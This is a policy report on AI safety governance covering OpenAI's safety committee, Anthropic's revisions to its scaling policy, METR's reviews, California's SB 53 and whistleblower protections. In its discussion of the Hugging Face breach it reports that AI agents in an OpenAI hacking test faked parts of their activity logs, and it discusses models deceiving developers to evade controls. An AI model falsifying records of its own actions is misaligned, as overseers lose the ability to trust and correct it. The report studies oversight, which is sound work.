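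This meets the commitment as Delaware described it, which was to have two directors who do not serve on the company's board. California's wording is less clear because it refers to "at least one current" director of the nonprofit. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and OpenAI should have moved an existing director off the company's board. OpenAI had said that a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation, which fits the stricter reading. The difference matters a little because moving an existing director would have reduced the number of people with duties to both boards.

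Christiano's experience should make the committee harder to mislead. He led alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later tested advanced models for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 15 per cent over the next three years. He said his appointment was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices and asked people to judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

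The company's first annual report on its progress towards the mission would be an obvious place to look for such results. OpenAI promised to publish a report at least annually, so the first was due around the same time as the second director. OpenAI had not published one when Not For Private Gain reviewed its commitments in September, and none appears to be public as of early December 2026. OpenAI could argue that the report is not late, because the agreement sets no date for the first one.

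A report might still reveal nothing about the committee, since OpenAI has promised only to show progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to explain when the committee has delayed or halted models and what it knew before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI could disclose the number of delays, their length and the general reasons for them without revealing how its models work. For now, almost everything the public knows about how the committee has used its power comes from Kolter's answers in Musk's lawsuit.

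## Anthropic's safety policy and outside review

OpenAI promised two attorneys general that a committee of directors would keep the power to stop a release. Anthropic's main safety rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company wrote for itself. Its executives can propose changes to the policy, and its board can amend it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the policy's promise to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. Later that year, it gave an outside group unusually close access to its research data, and the group disagreed with what Anthropic had told the public.

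### Who decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, took effect on 8 July. It requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models, the safeguards in place and the reasons for proceeding. Staff with relevant expertise assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues review it for weaknesses. The draft and the reviewers' comments then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy.

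Amodei and the officer "make the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on what Anthropic will develop or release. The experts therefore only advise them, both on the facts and on what to do. But the two must send the board their decision along with the report and the internal comments, so objections from staff should reach the directors. At Google, by contrast, senior leaders may have seen only an edited assessment of Bard.

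The same papers go to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to choose some of its directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company.

| Who | Main powers under the policy | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff experts | Assess the risks and draft the Risk Report | Executives can reject their conclusions. |
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve the report and decide on development and release | They sometimes need the approval of the board and the Trust. |
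| Board | Approves changes to the policy and some Risk Reports | It usually learns of a decision after executives have made it. |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Can request an outside review, and approves the choice of reviewers and some Risk Reports | The board must consult it about policy changes but does not need its consent. |
| Outside reviewers | Read a nearly complete Risk Report and publish their criticisms | They cannot stop a release. |

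The Trust has a veto in one situation. A developer can defend a risky release by arguing that competitors' models already pose similar dangers, so one more adds little risk. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. This rule is useful because a company racing its competitors will often be tempted by that argument. But somebody has to judge whether the argument played a major role, and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also helped make the decision.

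The policy also does not specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, and it gives the officer no protection against dismissal.

### Reporting a breach

Anthropic's staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy to the officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must receive it. The policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive.

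Anthropic must investigate each report and update the board every quarter, including on reports it could not confirm. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, and it may tell the public. It also promises to protect people who make reports from retaliation. It says it will not use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company, to stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public. A revised procedure from February 2026 also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026).

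At least 200 employees must receive the full Risk Report, so they can notice if the public version is misleading. Before July, all staff with ordinary clearance were supposed to get it. Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the information was highly sensitive and the company was growing.

These are better protections than Karl-Henrik Grinnemo had at Karolinska, at least on paper. They apply to breaches of the policy, though, so an employee who thinks an amendment has made the policy too weak has no breach to report.

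### The promise to pause

The first version of the policy, from 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison by the research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The 2024 version kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

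The rewrite of 24 February 2026 separated what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include publishing safety goals and Risk Reports, and maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The more demanding standards, such as a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not use a very capable model to cause a catastrophe, became recommendations for the industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

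Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can greatly speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case Anthropic would delay until it could do the same. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances.

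Anthropic reasoned that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

This is a reasonable argument against an absolute promise, but every developer can make it, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The remaining promises are also least likely to apply when competition is close, which is when keeping a promise to pause would set a developer back most and be worth most to the public. One promise depends on clear evidence that Anthropic is ahead, which it would lack in a close race, and a single careless competitor would be enough to cancel the other.

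The timing also gave critics reason for suspicion. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to publish a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. But Anthropic had already volunteered to write similar reports for its most capable models, so changing the rule saved it little work.

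### The critics' statement

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement in November 2026, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. In it, leading figures condemned the company for a "reckless race to recursive self-improvement". Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the institute and its president, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing to develop AI that can build itself.

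Amodei answers that a leading company can pull the others towards better practices, because they compete with it for staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) conceded "a real tension", since a company that leads also speeds up the field. He argued that Anthropic had several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Even if he is right, this does not settle whether Anthropic should have dropped its promise to pause, because a good record does not bind the company to act the same way later, as the promise would have.

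### Changing a rule instead of breaking it

A leader who has a safety rule changed before acting against it leaves no breach for employees to report or auditors to find. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it has followed its safety policy, but the review covers procedure, so a properly approved amendment that weakened the rules would pass.

There are legitimate reasons to amend a policy like this often. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that the short deadline had led to rushed work. That may well have been true, but the change also suited Anthropic, which had just missed the deadline.

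Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. Some changes made it stricter. In April, for example, the Trust gained the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. The threshold for automated AI research changed twice.

Anthropic can reach this threshold in two ways. Its models might become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or it might observe or expect AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely. Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one, which does not necessarily happen when researchers work twice as fast. If better algorithms and more computing power normally make training 9 times as effective in a year, the doubled rate would make it 81 times (9 × 9) as effective.

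The July amendment excluded a case that the earlier wording had left open, in which AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be, but progress is slowing for other reasons, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold was meant to warn of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace might simply continue. That reasoning is sound enough, but the company was narrowing a warning threshold while approaching it, and its next Risk Report covered the situation only a week after the change. In Anthropic's favour, it declared four months later that it had met the narrower threshold anyway.

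All these changes are public, and Anthropic posts marked-up copies. Anyone could compare the texts from before and after February and object to the change, but no outside reader could stop it, and the Trust could only advise.

### METR's reviews

Under the policy, outside reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic. The company must arrange a full review only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. So if Anthropic concludes that no model has crossed the threshold, it no longer has to let outsiders check that conclusion. The Trust can still request a review, which Anthropic must then arrange.

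Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, review several of its reports. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. That conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude to reveal much about the overall risk.

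METR's next review, published in October, was less extensive and examined whether models might secretly work against the company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

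METR had much better access for a third project, on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. It controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, as the consultant Markus Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

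METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Its main measure combined scores on many tests and gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration but considered this very uncertain.

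### What the August report left out

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered its models as of 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". It was less certain in the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

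METR calculated from the private figures that one early indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its warning threshold.

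Anthropic's public statement was defensible, since its best estimate was below 2. Webull reported that Anthropic also told readers it had become less confident, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in the models. But readers could not tell how close the estimate was to 2. None of this shows that an executive overruled the staff who made the estimate, but leaving their doubts out of the public version still made the finding more reassuring.

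The correction was also slow. METR published its review on 5 November, almost four months after the date the report covered, and Anthropic's models had kept improving in the meantime.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing its main conclusions. But it removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

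METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw all of it might still disagree with METR.

Anthropic's reason is serious. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could worsen the risk METR was studying. But the information is also commercially valuable, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction served safety and how much served the business. Showing the full report to a public body that could keep it confidential would be one way to check. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and supported a proposal for Congress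 to subpoena the company.

### Meeting the threshold

Anthropic's position on the threshold changed quickly in early November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes two versions of the prospectus for the company's share offering.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| August | Anthropic reported that its models had not met the threshold. |
| Early November | It told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. |
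| 5 November | METR published its assessment and its review of the August report. |
| 9 November | Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called this uncertain. |
| 10 November | It told investors that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. |

The last two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole.

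METR's finding may have influenced Anthropic's determination, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The determination came five days after METR's report, and one of Anthropic's stated grounds was the overall rate of progress, which METR had measured. On 6 November Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not taken part in the project, wrote that the threshold appeared to have "already been crossed" (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). But Anthropic had warned investors that it was close to the threshold before METR published anything. Anthropic had the same internal data as METR and must have read the report before publication to redact it. It was also about to sell shares, which gave it a strong reason not to understate a risk to investors.

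Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. Its plan for this stage includes ambitious security research, thorough logging and monitoring of its internal AI development, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and outside review of its Risk Reports. It had already launched the security projects by April and, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, completed another planned measure in October, a better system for finding ways around its own safeguards. Anthropic recommends stricter standards for this stage but no longer promises to follow them alone.

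Even the duty to arrange an outside review may have a gap. The detailed rule applies to a Risk Report that covers a model across the threshold, but Anthropic declared the threshold met based on models it expected to build. It could argue that no existing model triggers the rule yet. That argument would be hard to reconcile with its own plan for this stage, which includes outside review of its Risk Reports, and the Trust could settle the matter by requesting a review.

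### The Trust after the share offering

The share offering did not change the Trust's powers under the safety policy. The July version was still in force when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December, so the Trust could still request reviews, approve reviewers and veto a Risk Report that relied heavily on comparisons with competitors.

The trust's power to choose directors depends on the company's legal documents, so it could change without any amendment to the policy. This power is more important than the trust's right to discuss changes to the policy. The board approves every change, so trustees who can choose enough of the directors could prevent the policy from being weakened. Public shareholders have money at stake when Anthropic delays a model, which makes it more important that investors can't take this power away.

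On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier, so executives can still choose caution without a binding rule, but they can also end the pause when they like. The threshold Anthropic had just met concerns AI that speeds up research inside the company, and a pause on general release does not by itself slow that research.

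## Laws on published safety rules and retaliation

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to follow their published safety rules while those rules are in force. A company such as Anthropic can still rewrite its safety policy whenever its board agrees. The law also protects some employees who report dangers or violations.

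SB 53 turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty but lets the company decide what to promise. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and then checks what they say about those precautions.

### What companies must publish

The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers two groups of companies. A *frontier developer* has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A *large frontier developer* also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, counted two publicly known frontier developers,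 OpenAI and xAI, of which only OpenAI was large. That count is almost a year old, and more companies probably qualify now.

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, which safeguards it applies, and how it reviews those thresholds and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The act does not set these thresholds or specify who decides whether a model has crossed one. A California Assembly committee noted that an earlier draft prescribed no particular standards for these plans.

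The framework has to cover only *catastrophic risk*, which the act defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

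By the day it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must explain the removals and keep the full text for five years. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

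A company may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

The company can still change its framework. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. An executive could perhaps drop a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change a month later, though a court might hold that the old rule binds the company until it publishes the new one.

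### Incidents and penalties

A frontier developer must report a *critical safety incident* to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident count only if someone has already been harmed. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows catastrophic risk is materially higher. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

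The Hugging Face breach was an early test of these definitions. In August 2026 Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. There were no reports of deaths or of damage near $1 billion. But the fourth definition is harder to rule out, because the agents faked parts of their activity logs and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not deception. The state would still have to show that the agents' behaviour materially raised the risk of catastrophe. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the breach.

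Only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking these rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in under 18 hours. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity, which may worry executives more than the fine.

The attorney general has to find out about a violation before enforcing the act. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

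An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Without such a requirement, companies can set the terms of outside reviews. Mission Local reported that METR and Redwood Research agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded to the breach.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had previously opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

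### Which employees the law protects

SB 53 gives its fullest protection to *covered employees*, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it may not use a contract to stop them from reporting. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate.

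Other employees have less protection. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no law. According to LawAI, neither law protects contractors, even though AI companies often hire them to attack models to find weaknesses. SB 53 also doesn't expressly protect someone who goes to the press or the public.

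San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) found that early drafts also covered contractors and board members, but that lawmakers narrowed the definition in the first week of September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise, saying that if the law protected more people, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, and that companies had a real interest in keeping trade secrets. That is a better argument against protecting leaks to the press than against protecting confidential reports to the attorney general. Whistleblowers' reports are also exempt from California's public records law.

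A covered employee can report a danger before harm occurs and needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that it exists, so the newspaper overstated its case in saying that the act protects no one until then. The high threshold for a catastrophic risk may still discourage people from reporting. A model that could help someone kill 50 people falls one death short of it, and nobody can forecast a death toll that precisely.

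Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting problems. The company must update the person who made the report every month, and it must share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. It doesn't have to share a report or its response with an officer or director accused in that report.

Anonymity may be hard to keep, because only a few people may know about a particular test result and the act does not forbid the company from trying to work out who reported it. LawAI also found that the act requires good faith to use the channel but reasonable cause for protection from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly supported worry could lose both anonymity and protection.

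### An executive releases a model against the evaluator's finding

Suppose a company's framework requires a particular safeguard to be working before the company releases any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. On 1 March an evaluator reports that a new model has crossed this threshold. The safeguard isn't ready, but the chief executive orders its release for 3 March.

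The legal position depends largely on who the framework says should decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

| Question | The framework makes the evaluator's result decisive | The framework lets the chief executive decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the release break the framework? | Yes. | Probably not, if the chief executive followed the stated process and decided that the model was below the threshold. |
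| What must the company publish by 3 March? | A summary of the assessment and its result | A summary of the assessment and its result, which may present the chief executive's conclusion |
| What can the attorney general sue over? | The breach of the framework, and any misleading statement about it | A misleading statement, unless it was reasonable and made in good faith |
| What can the evaluator report with protection? | The violation, and the danger if it could be catastrophic | The danger if it could be catastrophic, and any suspected violation |

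The release does not count as a critical safety incident in either case, so the company does not have to file an incident report with the Office of Emergency Services. Its regular summaries to that office cover only internal use. If the published summary leaves out the evaluator's disagreement, outsiders may never learn of it.

The evaluator can use the anonymous channel on 1 March, but the directors might not see the report until the end of May. Even then, SB 53 does not require them to act on it. The evaluator could instead go straight to the attorney general, who could sue the company for breaking its framework or misleading the public. The act gives neither the attorney general nor the Office of Emergency Services an express power to stop the release.

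If the company fires the evaluator, the law offers more protection. The evaluator must show that the report was probably a contributing factor. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the evaluator anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps protect the evaluator from a counter-accusation like the one Karl-Henrik Grinnemo faced at Karolinska, because the company would need strong evidence that the accusation was not a pretext. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and that order stays in force during an appeal. An evaluator who wins can recover legal fees. The state can also fine the company, but only up to $10,000 per violation.

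The evaluator may be able to keep the job, but SB 53 gives them no right to have the finding obeyed or to appeal against the release. The act requires companies to describe their internal governance but doesn't say how much power reviewers should have. If a company's framework doesn't make a finding decisive, leaders may reject the finding as long as they don't mislead anyone about the risk.

### The incentive to promise less

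If two companies release similar models without outside testing, both take the same risk. But if one had promised in its framework to arrange outside tests before every release, and the other had said that it might, only the first has broken the law.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said of companies under California's AI safety law, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are" (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). A company's lawyers therefore have a good reason to remove firm commitments and add words such as "may" and "where appropriate". Ambitious promises can still attract staff and customers, but a company can put them in a separate document that the law does not enforce.

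OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026, the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations in California and the European Union, and named it as its official framework under SB 53. The group Not For Private Gain called the new document "watered-down". The wording supports most of the group's specific complaints, but the new framework also covers some risks that the older one does not.

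| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development of the most dangerous models | Requires a halt at the Critical level until safeguards are in place | Bars deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but states no duty to halt development |
| Outside experts | Commits OpenAI to work with them on tests, according to Not For Private Gain | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
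| Safety Advisory Group | Determines whether a model has crossed a threshold | Its recommendations inform the decision "as available and appropriate" |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight |
| Risks | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |

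Two of the complaints need qualifying. Under the new framework, OpenAI may approve a model for continued development if the risk is acceptable, which implies that it might withhold approval otherwise. The framework also refers readers to the older document for details of how OpenAI makes deployment decisions. The attorney general could argue that this reference makes those details legally binding, but a court might disagree.

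The new framework covers more risks, but its commitments on some of them are also limited. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and sets no levels for it, and most of its levels for loss of control are exploratory too. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so an evaluator's result would not settle the question.

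OpenAI replies that the Preparedness Framework still applies and includes practices that go beyond the law, while the newer document applies the relevant parts of it to specific legal duties. This is a fair answer to the charge that OpenAI has abandoned its older promises, and in August 2026 the company paused work on Astra, as the older framework had led people to expect. But if OpenAI breaks a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, the attorney general probably can't penalise it for failing to follow its official framework. The difference between the two documents is consistent with the incentive to promise less, but it can't show that OpenAI wrote the new one for that reason.

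Even the narrower framework has led to a dispute. In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The new framework describes three risk tiers, or levels of danger, but Nolan and Forlini found that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Its safety reports for these models had no section on loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied, and pointed to its published safety reports and frameworks.

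The complaint is weaker on the missing tiers, because OpenAI promises in its framework to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and does not clearly promise to publish them. The missing section on loss of control is more serious. OpenAI says in the framework that it currently estimates this risk, and SB 53 requires a summary of such assessments and their results by the time of release. OpenAI might say that it covered the subject elsewhere in its reports. If it assessed the risk and published nothing about the assessment, that would be hard to reconcile with the act.

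### New York, Europe and Congress

Illinois and New York have also passed laws on advanced AI that rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write detailed rules, so New York could eventually specify things that California leaves to companies. Developers will have 72 hours to report incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to a summary by BillTrack50.

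MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final RAISE Act dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections. But New York's general whistleblower law already protects people who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that this law covers contractors and applies even if only one person could be seriously harmed. A contractor who finds a dangerous flaw may have better protection in New York than in California, although only California wrote special protections for AI workers.

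The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out steps developers can take to comply with the EU's AI Act (METR, 2026). Developers choose whether to sign the code, but the AI Act applies to them either way. The European Commission published the code in July 2025 and was due to gain the power to fine developers of these models in August 2026. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises a written plan to correct any failure to follow the code, but it makes no matching promise for SB 53.

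The EU's whistleblower directive also covers reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors and, as LawAI points out, family members, which matters because couples often both work for AI companies. In some emergencies, it also protects people who go public. Like SB 53, it protects people who report problems but does not require the company to accept their conclusions.

The United States has no equivalent national law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI security weaknesses or violations of federal law, and would bar companies from removing those protections by contract. In January 2026, CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit*, a guide for California lawyers, described federal AI proposals in general as stalled. There is no public sign that Congress has passed Grassley's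 bill since.

By September 2026, Senate negotiators had drafted a more ambitious bill, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. SB 53 gives no outside body that power. But the draft would also override state AI laws, so employees in California could lose protections unless Congress replaced them.

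### Disputes over silence and retaliation

The best-documented dispute at an AI company concerns OpenAI's exit agreements. William Saunders, who had worked on the company's Superalignment safety team, resigned in February 2024. That September, he told a Senate committee that departing staff would lose all their equity in OpenAI unless they promised not to criticise the company and to keep the promise secret, according to testimony quoted by San Francisco Public Press. Equity often makes up much of an AI employee's pay, so OpenAI could put great pressure on staff without dismissing or suing them.

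In May 2024, after the terms became public, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the clause should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. OpenAI then removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from them. The change was important, but even an unused threat could have kept people quiet, because employees deciding whether to sign could not know whether OpenAI would carry it out.

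In June 2024 Saunders and 12 others from OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies to end practices that discourage people from speaking out. SB 53, which came later, addresses part of their complaint by banning contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the authorities. The act doesn't stop a company from asking departing staff not to criticise it in public, and San Francisco Public Press points out that it doesn't address taking back equity. The act also refers to employees, so its protection for people who have already left is less certain.

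Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left the company in 2020 after a conflict over a paper on the environmental costs and biases of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, protested, and Google fired her in February 2021. Google said Mitchell had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell later said she had been terrified that she was "never going to get a job in tech again".

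Both accounts of Mitchell's dismissal could be true. An employee can break a security rule while gathering evidence of unfair treatment, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against a critic than against anyone else. SB 53's burden of proof is meant for disputes like this, because it requires the company to show that it would have fired the person anyway. But even if the law had existed then, it would not have applied to Mitchell's case, because she was protesting a colleague's treatment, not reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of a safety framework.

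The two reviewers who wanted Google to block Bard in 2023 would probably have had the same problem. Each dangerous answer might have hurt one person or a few, far below California's threshold of more than 50 in a single incident.

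## What a binding safety review would need

California's law protects some employees who report a dangerous model, but it doesn't require anyone to act on the report. Each company still decides how much power its reviewers have. The table compares the cases in which leaders accepted, rejected or avoided a finding. It leaves out Harvard's case against Francesca Gino, which is still in court.

| Case | Who chose the reviewers | Who could reject the finding | Published? | Appeal | What happened to those who complained | Outcome |
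| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karolinska, 2015 | The university, which picked an outsider | The vice-chancellor | Yes, before his decision | None for complainants | The university later found one guilty as a co-author | Rejection, then acceptance three years later |
| Copenhagen, 2003 | The faculty | The faculty | No | None for the assessors | A new panel judged the next dissertation | Doctorate in 2006, revocation in 2017 |
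| Rochester's early inquiries | The university | The university | Only the result | None for students | Officials gave the students little attention | Three clearances, then a misconduct finding in 2024 |
| Bell Labs, 2002 | The company | The company | Yes | None, but the report included Schön's reply | No reported penalty | Acceptance and dismissal |
| Dartmouth, 2026 | The president | The president | Yes | None | The complaints came from the press | The provost resigned |
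| Imanishi-Kari, 1994–96 | A federal office | An appeals board | The appeal ruling | A full rehearing for the accused | Local reviewers saw an ordinary scientific disagreement | The board cleared her |
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | OpenAI and Microsoft | There was no finding to reject | No | None | No reported penalty | Microsoft reportedly skipped the review |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | OpenAI and Microsoft | Unclear | No | None | No reported penalty for checking | A review, after Mira Murati checked |
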